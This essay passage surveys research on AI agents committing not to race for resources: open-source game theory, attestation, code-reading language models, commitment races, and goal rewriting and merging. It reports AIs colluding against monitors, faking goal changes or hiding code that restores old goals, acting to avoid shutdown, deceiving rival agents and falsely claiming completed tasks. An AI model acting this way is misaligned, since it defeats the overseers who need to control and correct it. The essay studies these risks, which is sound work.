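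Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that the result survives a limit on proof length, provided the limit is large enough. When they described such a pair to about 100 computer science students and academics, around 95 per cent guessed that the programs would fail to cooperate. They also examined a program that holds unless it can prove that its rival will grow. This program sounds friendlier than FairBot, but two copies of it both grow, because the same theorem gives each a proof that the other will grow. An agent that wants to avoid a race should therefore ask for evidence of restraint instead of giving its rivals the benefit of the doubt.

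Restraint also has to be conditional. Barasz and colleagues describe another program, PrudentBot, that holds only if it can prove both that its rival will hold against it and that the rival would grow against a program that always grows. PrudentBot holds with FairBot and with copies of itself, but grows against any program that holds unconditionally.

In practice, programs will often know only part of each other's code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked many of the earlier results by computer and then tested partial knowledge in prisoner's dilemma experiments. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain. Duclaux and colleagues warn that the same knowledge could help AIs collude when developers use one to check another, as they often do. Transparency that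 prevents a race between AIs could therefore also make them harder for people to control.

### Faked code and unreadable networks

An agent could show its rival one program and run another, or swap programs after the inspection. One defence is remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware certifies which software it is running. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that uses it to check what an agent does without looking inside the agent. The agent runs in a sealed environment called the Airlock. Before each use of a tool, it must supply a proof that the action complies with an agreed contract.

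In one example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a family's trip. It may spend at most 2,000 euros and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the booking does not go through because no proof exists that it is allowed. The Airlock also holds the agency's 300-euro fee and releases it once the agent proves that the job is complete. A developer could similarly place computing time in escrow, so that an agent it planned to replace would not have to rely on the developer's word.

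The family and the agency still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. Limited scope is a bigger problem for an agreement not to race. Ciliberto and colleagues deal with one agent under one contract, and the contract controls only what passes through the Airlock. If the agent has a copy on a computer elsewhere, the copy can grow freely.

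Inspection is harder still when the agent is a neural network. Anyone with both files can confirm that two networks are identical, but the billions of numbers in them do not reveal the networks' goals. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, add that no general method can verify every possible program. An agent that wants others to trust it can still choose a design that is easy to verify, for instance by letting a short, readable program control its access to new computers. Critch and colleagues point out that agents like FairBot reward such designs, since they cooperate only with rivals whose restraint they can prove.

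### Language models that read code

Lin and colleagues propose having language models write their strategies as ordinary code and read each other's. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models could understand such code. They showed models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs had no comments or descriptive class names, and 84 per cent when the researchers had scrambled every name.

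Whether 88 per cent is good enough depends on how many rivals are trustworthy. Suppose the reader is equally accurate about programs that would hold and programs that would not. If half of all programs would hold, one that the reader approves has an 88 per cent chance of holding. In the Hold and Grow game, when growing alone is worth 3, an agent needs that chance to be at least two thirds before it should hold. If only a tenth of programs would hold, the chance falls to 45 per cent, and the agent should grow. Newer models probably read code better, but a rival may also write code to deceive them. Nobody had a reason to do that when writing these 239 programs.

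Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. Over ten rounds, each copy revised its program after seeing the opponent's last version. Agents told to deceive where it helped did not do much better than their opponents. However, when the researchers simulated evolution among the agents, readable code did not reliably favour honesty. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both an honest population and a deceptive one were stable. In a game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximize their score displaced both honest and deceptive agents. The model could also write a different program for the next round, so reading an agent's code revealed little about what it would do later.

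A language model may promise to do something that it has no way of doing. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" to models that could not act after the conversation. With no tools and no information about this limit, four small open models made an impossible promise or falsely claimed to have done the job in 45.9 per cent of responses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent. An agent's promise not to grow next month is just as empty if nothing in the system will apply it then.

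### Trusting a copy

An agent facing an exact copy of itself may not need to inspect anything. If it is sure that the copy will choose as it does, it is choosing between 4 for holding and 2 for growing. When growing alone is worth 5, it should hold as long as the chance of a matching choice is above 71 per cent. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that the situation closely resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take account of a prediction someone has already made about your choice.

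Copies that reject this reasoning will all grow, so similarity can also guarantee a race. Nearly all of Chupilkin's basic games between two copies of GPT-5 ended in an attack. A model's record of cooperation also doesn't guarantee that its next version will cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found cooperation rates across 25 models ranging from 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent in Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. An agent that trusts a rival therefore has to check again whenever a new version replaces that rival.

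### Rushing to commit first

Agents that can make binding promises can also make more believable threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes two agents dividing $100, who both get nothing if they can't agree. If one changes itself so that it would hate to accept less than $80, and the other knows this, the other will probably settle for $20. But if both have made the same change, both get nothing.

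Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, even if it hasn't yet thought carefully about what to demand. Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race in 2019. It is like the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw away the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same. Two well-meaning AIs could end up at war if each committed early to punishing unfair demands and they disagreed about what was fair.

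One proposed defence is to accept unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose an agent thinks $50 is fair and its rival demands $80. If the agent accepts with a probability just under 62.5 per cent, the rival gets slightly less than $50 on average and would have done better to ask for $50. Small disagreements do limited damage, since the agent still accepts about 91 per cent of the time if the rival sincerely thinks $55 is fair. But the rival has to know about this policy before it commits, so the agent still has some reason to hurry.

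*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, argued that an agent could escape pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. The author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the method might stop a small clash between commitments from escalating.

Irrevocable commitments are also dangerous when they rest on a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Such a system deters attacks partly because nobody can easily stop it, and a false alarm could be catastrophic for the same reason. The report recommends that people remain able to intervene in such cases, even though this makes the commitment less credible.

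### Changing goals to win trust

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent may want to rewrite its own final goal, which seems to contradict the idea that agents guard their goals. For this to happen, they say, the agent must expect the change to serve its old goal and care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its goal.

At its original 30 per cent risk of shutdown, the chess program expects to play 7,000 of its 10,000 games. Suppose it offers to change its goal to give weight to the engineers' wishes as well as to chess. This takes up a tenth of its playing time but reassures the engineers, and the chance of shutdown falls to 5 per cent. The program now expects to play 0.95 × 9,000 = 8,550 games. It can't get the same result by promising to behave well while keeping its old goal, because the engineers would expect it to break the promise once they could no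 longer switch it off.

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent kept its goal because nobody else in the model reacted to that goal. The two results are therefore consistent, since an agent guards its goal unless others will treat it better for changing it. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI far stronger than everyone else would have no such reason to change its goal, so this incentive would do little to protect people from an AI that already had that much power.

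The program would do even better if it could fake the change, and the engineers know this. It might also change its goal for real but hide code that later restores the old one. The changed program would not want the old goal back, so it would have to search itself for such code. Others would still worry that it might revert, which makes the change less valuable.

Fierce competition could take this much further. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs with the same technology, all close to running out of the resources they need to survive. An AI that gives slightly more weight to being a good ally attracts more help, so its competitors must do the same to survive. The survivors end up giving almost all their weight to influencing each other and very little to their original goals. They could agree to limit these changes, but each could cheat in a way that only one neighbour saw. An agent that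 joined such a race to protect its goal could therefore give up most of that goal in order to compete.

### Merging goals

Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that AIs with similar enough goals could merge. Miller and colleagues apply the idea to AIs with completely different goals. In their example, one AI wants paper clips and the other wants thumbtacks, and each changes its goal to give equal weight to both. Both AIs can gain by sharing their steel this way, because a war would destroy some of it.

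The agents would have to write the new goal carefully. If it adds the number of paper clips to the number of thumbtacks, and a tonne of steel makes slightly more thumbtacks than paper clips, the best plan is to make only thumbtacks. A goal that multiplies the two numbers avoids this, because it scores highest when each product gets half the steel.

A merged goal can also lead to an outcome that one of the partners would never have accepted. In Miller and colleagues' example, the two AIs meet a powerful third AI that wants thumbtacks and hates paper clips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They give in because, under their merged goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paper clips. The AI that originally wanted paper clips now wants none to exist. It could have prevented this by refusing in advance any later change that would not serve its original goal. But a partner might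 trust it less if it could still reject changes on the basis of that goal.

Merging would solve one problem that inspection does not. If two AIs put everything they control into a single successor, neither would have a separate force left to use against the other. They would still have to check that neither had held anything back and that the successor had the goal they agreed on.

### Checks that would make holding back safe

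To hold back safely, an agent needs to know that its rival is not growing, and to find out in time if that changes. It doesn't need to know everything the rival wants. Suppose growing alone is worth 5 if nobody notices. If the rival detects it in time, the rival grows too and both get 2. The table shows how confident an agent must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same.

| Chance of detecting growth in time | Confidence needed |
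|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 86 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 11 per cent |

Below about 33 per cent, growing is better no matter how much the agent trusts its rival. Good detection makes secret growth less profitable and gives the agent time to respond.

How often the agent has to check depends on how fast a rival could grow. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a month of secret growth would put the rival about 21 per cent ahead of an agent that had not grown. Monthly checks might be enough if attackers needed a large lead, but not if 21 per cent were decisive.

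The checks would have to cover every copy of the agent and all the computers it could use, including any it rented through someone else. It is easier to measure an agent's processors and electricity use than its intentions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also describes cryptographic methods that could show how someone trained a model, or which model produced an answer, without exposing private data. The paper noted that, as of early 2025, no one had yet found practical uses for agents' ability to read each other's code.

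Privacy matters because an honest agent may have weaknesses to hide. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the AI cannot lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak and destroy it. If everyone knows the AI can lie, attackers stay unsure and raid only the fields. An agent with poor defences might therefore refuse a full inspection even if it had no plans to grow. It would have less to fear from a program that inspected it and reported only whether it was growing.

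The response to a warning should be reversible. Suppose two agents each inspect the other once a month, and each inspection has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 21 per cent. If any alarm automatically started a race, the agreement would probably fail within three years even if neither agent ever broke it. A second inspection before either side grew would prevent most of these failures, but waiting for it would be safe only if a few more days of secret growth could not decide the contest.
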